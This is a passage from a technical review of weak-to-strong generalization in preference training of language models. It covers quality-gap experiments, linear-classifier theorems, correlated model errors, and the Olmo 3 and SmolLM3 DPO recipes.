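They had a 27B reward model score several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then built datasets in which chosen quality and quality gap varied separately. The student's score on AlpacaEval was 12.7 before training. Each result below is an average of three runs:

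| Average score of chosen answers | Quality gap | AlpacaEval after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, with the chosen answers held fixed, added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Using better chosen answers with roughly the same gap added 8.7 and 7.1 points.

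The two papers disagree less about the gap than they appear to. Geng and colleagues also found that a wider gap stops helping after a certain point, and Pan and colleagues' datasets may all be past it. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even a gap of 1.34 means the chosen answer would be preferred about 79% of the time. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly identical.

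The disagreement over the quality of chosen answers is harder to settle. Geng and colleagues found that quality stops mattering once it is near the student's own level. Pan and colleagues don't report how their reward model scored the student's own answers, so their weaker sets of chosen answers may have been below that level, where both papers' results suggest that better answers help.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Pan and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt into five grades. They paired the best answers with the second-best in one dataset, and the second-best with the worst in another. The first dataset had better chosen answers, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers was more than twice as wide in the second. With UltraFeedback prompts, training on the first dataset gave a higher score on AlpacaEval (33.6 against 30.9), but training on the second gave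 higher scores on all four other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness. With the much smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, better chosen answers gave higher scores on four of the five benchmarks. The quality of the chosen answers clearly matters for AlpacaEval, but the evidence is mixed for the other skills that make up most of Geng and colleagues' average.

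The real conflict between the papers is over whether a student can become much better than the chosen answers it trains on. Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect this. They prove that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that isn't in the data. But the proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model. In the headings experiment, training on answers with two and three headings made answers with 81 headings common.

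Another of their theorems is more useful for reconciling the results. At the start of training, each pair moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The first term is the SFT update on the chosen answer. If the student writes the rejected answers throughout training, the second term averages to zero, and DPO becomes almost the same as SFT. Pan and colleagues tested this with their best chosen answers and UltraFeedback prompts. The student scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval after this kind of DPO and 35.8 after SFT.

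In that setting the chosen answers do limit how good the student can get, and weak ones would make it worse. When an even weaker model writes the rejected answers, the second term remains and cancels much of what the two generators have in common, including faults that SFT would have taught the student. Geng and colleagues' controlled test with the two Llama models fits this account. The 8B student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers to its own, even though the same 3B model's answers improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT when they were paired with rejected answers from a 1B model.

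## Why weak data can improve a stronger model, and why the effect fades

A student that copied its weak supervisor perfectly would be only as good as the supervisor. To do better, it has to learn what the supervisor gets right without copying all of its mistakes. Theorists have worked out when this happens in models simple enough to analyze. Most of their results concern weak labels, but Geng and colleagues also proved one for preference pairs.

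### The gain is at least the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that predicts a number for each input and trains on a weak supervisor's predictions. Even after training, the student and the supervisor still disagree on some inputs. The average squared disagreement is the misfit, and the theorem states that

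$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

The supervisor's error and the student's error are both average squared distances from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1.

The proof is geometric and treats every possible predictor as a point. The predictors that the student can learn form a set, which contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point in the set nearest the supervisor. From that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student could not have been at the nearest point. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of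 the squares of the other two sides, which gives the inequality.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- Training uses squared error.
- The set is convex, meaning that the average of any two predictors in it is also in it. This holds if a developer trains only the last linear layer of a pre-trained model, but generally not if training changes all the weights.
- The student can represent the truth exactly.
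- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without the last two assumptions. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible fit to the truth improves and the number of labels grows.

Disagreeing with its supervisor therefore doesn't by itself make a student better. A half-trained student also disagrees a lot, as does one that can't represent the truth. For the linear students that Li and Cai analyze, when training projects the labels onto what the student can represent, the student's gain over its supervisor is exactly $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2-A$, where $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent and $A$ is the error the student would have if trained on correct labels. If these are 1 and 2, the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's.

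Reward models train on a different loss, cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this loss, with the KL divergence between student and supervisor as the misfit. The guarantee requires the student to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$, whereas ordinary training minimizes the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{supervisor}\,\|\,\text{student})$. The student's output must also be a mixture of many output layers, because the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. With 100 layers, the measured gains closely matched the misfit. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary training that Burns and colleagues used. It also guarantees only lower cross-entropy, which doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

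The gain can be much larger than these examples suggest. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. That rate matches a known lower bound on the student's error. If training stops at a different time or the target is more complicated, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

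### When more weak labels hurt

A larger dataset usually helps when its labels are correct, but when the labels come from a weak teacher, more data can also teach the student more of the teacher's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) isolate this effect in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by giving the teacher and student the same linear model and training method.

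Suppose the model has $p$ adjustable weights and the student is trained on $m$ inputs labeled by the teacher. If $m$ is at least $p$, only the teacher's weights fit all the labels, so the student copies the teacher exactly and does no better. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit, and the method picks the set whose weights are smallest overall. The student then keeps only part of what the teacher learned, mostly in the directions along which the inputs vary most. If the teacher's errors lie mainly in other directions, the student outperforms the teacher.

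In one simulation, the model had 400 weights and the teacher had trained on 200 noisy examples. With fewer than about 17 weak labels, the student was worse than its teacher because it had learned too little. With more labels it beat the teacher, but that advantage has to vanish by 400 labels.

A second set of results covers a student that is actually stronger than its teacher, because it has more features. The number of labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller, can then limit how much of the teacher's error the student learns. For example, inputs might have 400 coordinates, 20 of which carry the signal, with 16 random features in the teacher and 320 in the student. By Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas, the student beats its teacher with about 45 to 143 labels, does worse with 143 to 649, and beats it again with more than 649. Above 320 labels, the student's number of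 features limits how much of the error it learns, and extra labels only reduce noise.

Too many weak labels therefore hurt only if nothing else stops the student from copying the teacher. In a language model, stopping training early may prevent this copying. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a nonlinear student with plenty of data and find that it corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues likewise found that their reward models' accuracy peaked during the first pass through the data.

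However, filtering can't supply what the labels leave out. In the linear regression analyzed in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out a teacher's noise, but whatever the teacher can't represent also limits the student. Fitting the labels even makes the student discard information it could have learned from better labels.

### What pre-training contributes

To outperform its weak supervisor, a student model must be biased toward the truth over the supervisor's mistakes, and pre-training is the obvious source of that bias. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models pre-training as finding the direction in which unlabeled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the truth, training on weak labels moves the student closer. If the student starts from a random direction instead, it learns almost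 nothing, even from correct labels.

Their bound on the student's squared distance from the truth is a weighted average of its starting distance and a floor. Longer training shifts the weight towards the floor, which includes the term

$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\phi$ measures how far the weak labels bias each training step and $\mu$ how strongly the correct signal pulls the student back. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training doesn't reduce it at all. The student improves quickly at first and then levels off at a distance that depends on the supervisor.

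The team then tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training. They trained each version on helpfulness and harmlessness preference data labeled by the small model in its family, Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. Roughly the first 15 Pythia versions failed to beat Pythia-1B. Later ones did increasingly well, until accuracy leveled off and began to fluctuate.

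Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to noise in the weak labels, but it could also have occurred because pre-training had stopped helping with these two tasks. Their explanation would be more likely if the strong ceiling kept rising while the student's accuracy stayed flat.

They also found that a version's results with weak labels closely tracked how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activations. On the Pythia harmlessness task, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in results. Some of that agreement comes from the design, because the students were linear layers on top of frozen models. Still, the result suggests that weak labels mostly teach a student which of its existing features to use.

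### A theorem for two weak teachers

In all of these results, the student learns to match a single supervisor. A preference pair also gives it a response to move away from. To study the effect of this second response, Geng and colleagues replaced the language models with linear classifiers that answer yes or no.

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. The truth is a direction $\theta^*$ in the same $d$-dimensional space, and the correct answer is "yes" when $x$ is less than 90 degrees from $\theta^*$. The student $\theta_0$ and the two teachers, $\theta_c$ (chosen) and $\theta_r$ (rejected), are also directions. A model's error rate is its angle to the truth divided by 180 degrees. The theorem uses the cosines of these angles, $\alpha_0$ for the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the teachers. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means accuracy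 no better than guessing.

For every input, training raises the student's probability for the chosen teacher's answer and lowers it for the rejected teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. When they disagree, the student moves towards $x$ or away from it, whatever its own prediction was. Averaged over all inputs, and with every model scaled to length 1, each step points in the direction

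$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r$$

The student therefore travels in a straight line, $\theta_0+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ grows with training. It improves if this line starts by turning towards the truth. The rate at which its cosine with the truth changes at $\lambda=0$ is

$$\langle v,\theta^*\rangle-\alpha_0\langle v,\theta_0\rangle$$

where the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The subtraction is there because a push in the direction the student already points makes its vector longer without turning it.

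Now split each model into a part along the truth and a remainder at right angles to it, which is its error: $\theta_0=\alpha_0\theta^*+e_0$, and likewise for the teachers. Substituting these gives the theorem's condition:

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

- $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ is the quality gap between the teachers. How good either of them is doesn't enter this factor.
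- $1-\alpha_0^2$ is the student's remaining room to turn. It equals the squared length of the student's error and shrinks to zero as the student approaches the truth.
- $\langle e_0,e_c-e_r\rangle$ is the overlap between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. If it is positive, training reinforces mistakes the student already makes. If it is negative, training corrects some of them.
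- The $\alpha_0$ in front of the overlap makes a given amount of overlap slightly more harmful to a better student.

The chosen teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. Training on its answers alone would eventually make the student a copy of it, but subtracting the rejected teacher leaves a direction that can improve on both. If $\kappa$ is positive, the dimension is large enough, and training stops at the right time, the student very probably improves by an amount of order $\kappa^2$.

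Most pairs of randomly drawn teachers meet the condition in high dimensions, because random directions are then nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of pairs meet it above 2,000 dimensions.

### How quickly the gain fades

In this example, the teachers have $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.2$, with accuracies of 67% and 56%, and all the errors are independent in 1,000 dimensions. The numbers below come from applying the paper's condition to this case, and Geng and colleagues do not report them.

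The lengths of the teachers' errors follow from their cosines, and because the errors are independent, the difference between them has a length of about $\sqrt{(1-0.5^2)+(1-0.2^2)}=\sqrt{1.71}\approx1.31$. The student's error has length $\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}$. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two, so that $a=0$ means no alignment. The condition $\kappa>0$ then becomes

$$a<\frac{0.3\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}}{1.31\,\alpha_0}$$

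The limit is about 0.17 for a student with $\alpha_0=0.8$ and about 0.033 for one with $\alpha_0=0.99$. In 1,000 dimensions, alignments that arise by chance have a standard deviation of about 0.032. The weaker student therefore fails only if the chance alignment is unfavorable by more than five standard deviations, while the stronger one fails if it is unfavorable by more than about one, which happens roughly 15% of the time.

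The size of the gain can be calculated too. When the errors don't overlap at all and training stops at the best possible moment, the student's final angle $\varphi$ to the truth satisfies

$$\cot^2\varphi=\cot^2\varphi_0+\frac{0.3^2}{1.71}$$

where $\varphi_0$ is its starting angle.

| Student's $\alpha_0$ | Accuracy before training | Tolerated alignment | Chance of failure | Best gain with no overlap |
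|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 79.5% | 0.17 | negligible | 0.22 points |
| 0.90 | 85.6% | 0.11 | 0.02% | 0.08 points |
| 0.95 | 89.9% | 0.075 | 0.9% | 0.03 points |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 0.033 | 15% | 0.002 points |

The gains are small throughout, and they shrink faster than the student's error rate. The student with 79.5% accuracy makes about 1% fewer errors, and the one with 95.5% accuracy makes about 0.05% fewer. If language models behaved the same way, weak pairs would stop helping well before the student ran out of mistakes to correct.

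Stopping too late also lowers accuracy. If training continued forever, the student would end up pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of 57%, which is worse than the chosen teacher and far worse than any of these students at the start.

### Errors that models share

The example assumes that the models' errors are independent, but real models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture.

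Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. It measured how strongly models correlated in which questions they got right, and found 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some of this correlation reflects hard questions that most models get wrong, but the study by Kim and colleagues avoids this by looking at which wrong answer each model chose.

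Shared errors hurt a student that learns from weak labels. If the student already tends to make the supervisor's mistakes, it will disagree with the supervisor less, and Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a smaller gain when this disagreement, or misfit, is smaller. This fits the finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.

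With preference pairs, the effect of shared errors depends on which models share them. Errors common to both teachers cancel in $e_c-e_r$, which leaves a cleaner signal. If the two teachers' errors in the example had a cosine of 0.9 with each other but still 0 with the student's, the best gain for the student with $\alpha_0=0.8$ would rise from 0.22 points to about 1.8. This is a reason to take both teachers from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did.

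Errors that the student shares with only one teacher don't cancel. If the student's error has a cosine of 0.5 with each teacher's error, the condition still holds by a wide margin. If the cosine is 0.5 with the chosen teacher's error and 0.2 with the rejected teacher's, $\kappa$ is slightly negative and training makes even the student with $\alpha_0=0.8$ worse. A higher cosine with the rejected teacher's error would help, because training would then push the student away from its own mistakes.

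The harmful imbalance may be more common. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors agree, even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. A strong student would then share more errors with the better of two weak generators than with the worse one, and this difference would grow as the student improved. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for the generators and students used in preference training.

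Choosing teachers from the same family doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel either. The two ZeroSearch agents whose answers made Qwen3-8B slightly worse came from one family. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports this result and suggests it may be because different language models simulated the search engine while the two agents trained, so their tasks differed in difficulty and they learned different things. The difference between the agents' answers would then reflect their training histories as well as their quality.

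### How far a linear classifier speaks for language models

The theorem best matches language-model training at the very start, when a DPO update also follows the difference between a chosen and a rejected term. After that, DPO makes smaller updates on pairs the student already orders correctly, and it measures every change against the frozen copy. The theorem's loss has neither feature, so its student keeps changing for as long as training continues. Real preference training can still overshoot badly, as it did in the experiment with bold headings.

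Some of the theorem's predictions match the experiments. A larger quality gap helps, and a better student gains less, as in Geng and colleagues' pilot with old answers. However, the theorem doesn't explain why the gain stopped growing beyond a certain quality gap with the 21 pairs of generators. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that training a language model is more complex than logistic regression.

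The linear model partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether the quality of chosen answers matters. The useful part of $\kappa$ depends only on the gap between the teachers, but better teachers also have smaller errors, so the same gap comes with less noise. Raising the teachers' cosines from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6 would roughly double the best gain for the student with $\alpha_0=0.8$.

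The example's percentages can't be applied to a real model, because they depend on the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions instead of 1,000, the student with $\alpha_0=0.99$ would fail about 37% of the time. Nobody knows what the equivalent number is for a language model. The parameter count is a poor substitute, because the errors of related models are not spread at random over billions of directions.

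The linear model also has only one target to learn, whereas a language model has many skills, and the difference between two generators can help one skill and harm another. In effect, each skill has its own $\kappa$. That would fit the results for the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, which improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT's mathematics but lowered its resistance to jailbreaks.

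## Reasoning models trained on pairs with a large quality gap

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the student stopped gaining once the quality gap was moderately wide, and their best dataset paired answers from a 3B model with answers from a 1.5B one. The developers of Olmo 3 used a far wider gap, with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Their students were reasoning models, which write out long working before giving a final answer.

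The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and Geng was on the Olmo 3 team. Tülu 3's method needs a judge and a varied pool of generators, while the size rule needs only two models. That pool would have been small because few reasoning models showed their full reasoning at the time.

### Imitation hurt and comparison helped

The team tested the idea on an early 7B version of Olmo 3 Think that had already been through SFT. They trained one copy with more SFT on the 32B model's answers and another with DPO on the pairs. The first column of numbers below gives the 32B model's lead over the 0.6B model.

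| Benchmark | Lead of 32B over 0.6B | Student before | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.1 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 49.1 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 48.4 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
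| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37.5 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 31.0 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 25.1 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 48.0 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered all ten scores, and DPO on the same chosen answers raised seven of them. The student also tended to gain more on benchmarks where the two generators were further apart. The rank correlation between the first column and the gain from DPO is about 0.7, though *Olmo 3* doesn't report it. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that the student learns each skill separately from a pair of generators.

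The harm from SFT is surprising, because the 32B model beat the student on all of these tests, and SFT on a stronger model's answers helped in Geng and colleagues' experiments. The Olmo team guesses that the new answers were worse than the ones the student had already learned from. Those came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the team had checked many of them for correctness. The prompts may also have contributed, because mathematics makes up more than a third of the SFT data but only about a tenth of the preference data. More SFT on the preference prompts would therefore shift the student's training away from mathematics, regardless of who wrote the answers.

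The experiment shows that an answer can be useless for imitation and still useful in a comparison, even when a stronger model wrote it. It isn't a weak-to-strong result, because the 32B model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 83.2 and the student 70.3, so the student could in principle have improved just by moving towards the stronger model. It also doesn't show how wide the quality gap has to be, because the team didn't test its reasoning models with better rejected answers.

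### The same recipe at 7B and 32B

The final Olmo 3 Think models came in two sizes, and both went through this kind of DPO. The team reports 17 scores before and after, without averaging them. The average change works out at +2.2 points for the 7B student and +2.0 for the 32B one. These are some of the individual changes:

| Benchmark | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | +6.7 | +9.5 |
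| LiveCodeBench | +7.3 | +6.1 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 | +4.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| MATH | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| IFEval | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Mean of all 17 | +2.2 | +2.0 |

The larger student had less room to improve, since it started at an average of 69.7 and the smaller one at 62.2. The larger student closed 6.5% of the gap between its starting average and a perfect score, and the smaller one closed 5.7%. These results show no sign that the pairs are less useful for larger students.

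That is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen responses, averages 74.8 on the same 17 tests and beat even the 32B student on 15 of them, so neither student was stronger than the model it learned from. The team also tried several learning rates and numbers of pairs for its models and kept the versions that scored best. The two students may therefore have had different amounts of training, and selecting them by benchmark score makes both gains look slightly larger than they were.

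The drop on instruction following is probably real. It appears at both sizes, on two benchmarks, and in the earlier 7B test. Its size at 32B is less certain, because another table in the same publication gives IFEval scores of 83.7 and 82.3, a fall of only 1.4 points. (None of the 17 tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, gained much more from DPO. Over the same 17 tests, DPO raised the 7B version's score by an average of 7.4 points and the 32B version's by 10.3. The preference data combined pairs written by Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. DPO also increased the number of tests on which the 32B version beat Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off from 3 to 11.

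The team trained Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, which already reasoned well. The 32B model scored 73.5 on AIME 2024 as a Think model, 12.7 after the Instruct SFT, and 35.2 after DPO. Much of the gain from DPO could come from restoring an ability that the second round of SFT had suppressed, so it may not show that the student overtook the model that generated its chosen responses.

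Tülu 3 spans models from 8B to 405B, but it can't show what happens when a student outgrows a fixed set of pairs. According to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, the recipe for the 405B model closely followed the one for 8B and 70B. The DPO stage mixed other models' answers with the student's own, so part of the data changed with the student.

### Making the rejected answers worse

The best evidence that the gap itself matters comes from the 7B Instruct model. The team first tried to modernize its older preference data with newer generators and a better judge, GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4o. The result was no better than the old data. The team suspected that nearly all the new generators were good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected answers. It then made the rejected answers worse on purpose:

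| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Old Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New generators and new judge | 55.4 |
| … with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| … and the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

The two changes to the rejected answers added 2.0 points. This is closer to a controlled test of the quality gap than anything in the Think experiments, although adding weak models to the pool can also change which answer the judge picks as best.

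In the failed modernization, the new data raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.2 to 47.5 but lowered the other eight scores by about 1.7 points on average. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have seen a large improvement. This bears on the dispute over chosen answers because Pan and colleagues also found that better chosen answers help most clearly on AlpacaEval.

Combining the two kinds of pair added another 2.8 points over the Qwen3 pairs alone. Around 70% of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The combination also recovered nearly all of the loss in instruction following. The Qwen3 pairs alone had lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, and adding the judged pairs raised it to 83.0.

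Choosing the larger model's answer also tended to favor longer answers. Qwen3 32B usually wrote more than Qwen3 0.6B, and in a fifth of the pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer. Students learned to write longer answers too. For the chat prompts, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This lowered mathematics scores somewhat, because longer working helps there, but the 7B student was better after the next stage of training.

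*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes other problems that the original research had not prepared the team for. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make up more facts in conversation, which the team traced to the bias towards length. The team also saw one SFT model score below another and then finish well ahead of it after DPO. A student's strength before preference training is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it will gain.

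### What remains after reinforcement learning

The last stage of Olmo 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answers, and a program checks them, for example by running code or comparing a numerical answer with the known solution. For chat, another model scores the answers. If this stage could reach the same result without DPO, the preference pairs would only have saved some time.

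The team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model, once straight after SFT and once after DPO. This raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 71.9 for the model with only SFT and from 72.7 to 74.1 for the model with DPO, which kept 2.2 points of its 2.6-point lead. The model without DPO finished ahead on only two benchmarks, by half a point or less. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, and longer training could still close the gap.

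The lead was smallest where the reinforcement learning trained a skill directly. On IFEval, DPO had lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, but after reinforcement learning both routes reached about 82 or 83. A developer who already plans a reinforcement learning stage can therefore repair the loss in instruction following with little extra work.

Some gains also disappeared. At 32B, DPO raised AlpacaEval from 69.1 to 78.6, but the score fell to 74.2 in the first released model and to 69.1 in version 3.1, which had about three times as much reinforcement learning. PopQA rose from 33.1 to 37.0 and then fell to 30.9. Mathematics and logic scores mostly kept rising.

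The team let the 7B model try each AIME problem up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The DPO model still did better than the SFT model, which suggests that it could solve some problems the SFT model could not solve within 32 tries. DPO therefore seems to do more than make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve now and then.

### A similar recipe for a 3B model

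Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, used nearly the same data to train its 3B reasoning model. *SmolLM3* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the delta learning paper, also describes pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers made more than 250,000 pairs from Tülu 3's prompts because there were no preference data with written-out reasoning. The 3B model was far weaker than Qwen3 32B, so this is ordinary strong-to-weak training with an unusually bad rejected answer.

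Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports a gain of 15 to 20 points on IFEval, the benchmark on which Olmo 3 Think got worse. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, because Hugging Face ran this test only on prompts about following instructions, which make up about a ninth of Olmo 3 Think's preference data. Hugging Face also used Tülu 3's own answers instead of Qwen3's for the mode without reasoning.

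The training loss was different too. Hugging Face compared several and chose one called APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimization. With $g(y)$ again standing for the shift in an answer's log-probability, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_l)\big)$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero has a separate loss term for each answer. The term for the chosen answer falls only when that answer becomes more likely, which counteracts likelihood displacement. This is appropriate when the chosen answers are better than the student's own, as they were here. With weak chosen answers, the same term would push the student towards answers it should avoid.

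*KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean model whose developers built preference pairs from Qwen3 models of several sizes but lacked the GPUs to train on them. The paper shows that the recipe is spreading, but adds no evidence about how well it works.

### When to stop

When the Olmo team varied the number of Qwen3 pairs, AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores rose until there were about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. The team went through the data only once, so adding pairs also meant training for longer. It treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

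Hugging Face tried between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs and found performance mostly stable, with some decline in reasoning mode beyond 100,000. The learning rate mattered more, and values above roughly a tenth of the SFT rate made reasoning mode worse. The released SmolLM3 used 169,000 pairs and a twentieth of the SFT rate.

The form of the DPO loss helps explain why training can go too far. Let $m=g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ be how far training has moved the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. If the same kind of contrast wins a share $q$ of the comparisons in the data, the average loss is

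$$-q\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta m)=q$. Take $\beta=0.1$. If the better kind of answer wins 75% of the time, the best value of $m$ is about 11, and training has a place to settle. At 99% it is about 46. At 100% there is no best value, and the loss keeps falling as long as $m$ grows.

When a 32B model's answer is always preferred to a 0.6B model's, the two answers will differ in many of the same ways in nearly every pair, some useful, such as correct working, and some useless, such as length. The loss then doesn't indicate when the student has changed enough, so the developer needs another way to decide when to stop training. This is one reason to expect pairs with a large quality gap to need more care than pairs from similar models, though neither team compared the two.

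Hugging Face also tested different values of $\beta$ and found that 0.1 worked best, while lower values left the student worse than before preference training. As the formula above shows, a smaller $\beta$ lets the student move further from the frozen copy, so the result fits the reading that students got worse when they could move too far. Hugging Face draws the opposite conclusion, taking the result as a sign that following the data closely is better than staying near the original model.

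### Reasoning pairs from models weaker than the student

Lee and colleagues at the bank Capital One ran a cleaner test of weak data. Their student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA. The weak answers came from two models in the open s1 family, and every pair used the 7B model's answer as the chosen one and the 3B model's as the rejected one. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 71.1%, the 7B generator 51.4% and the 3B generator 34.7%. The student outscored the 7B model on six of the seven.

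For comparison, they built strong pairs from DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from the same collection, using a checker to mark correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. SFT on R1's chosen answers improved the student, while SFT on the 7B model's chosen answers made it worse. DPO improved the student by similar amounts with either set of pairs. For DPO, then, pairs from two small models with no answer key worked about as well as pairs from a far stronger model and a checker, at least in mathematics.

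The two datasets differ in more than the strength of the models that wrote them, however. R1 wrote both answers in each strong pair, so neither answer came from a more capable model. If the gap matters, those pairs did not use all of R1's advantage. Pairs with R1's answer preferred over the 3B model's would have been a harder standard to match.

#### Two kinds of gap

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of quality gap. The *generator-level* gap is the difference in ability between the two models that generate the answers, and the *sample-level* gap is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Even when the generator-level gap is wide, some pairs have a small or negative sample-level gap.

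To measure the second kind, they had a large open model, GPT-OSS-120b, grade each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities: whether it used the facts in the problem correctly, whether the overall plan made sense, whether each step followed from the last (step coherence), whether the arithmetic was right, and how much of the text was useful.

They then kept the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones and replaced the chosen generator with stronger and stronger models:

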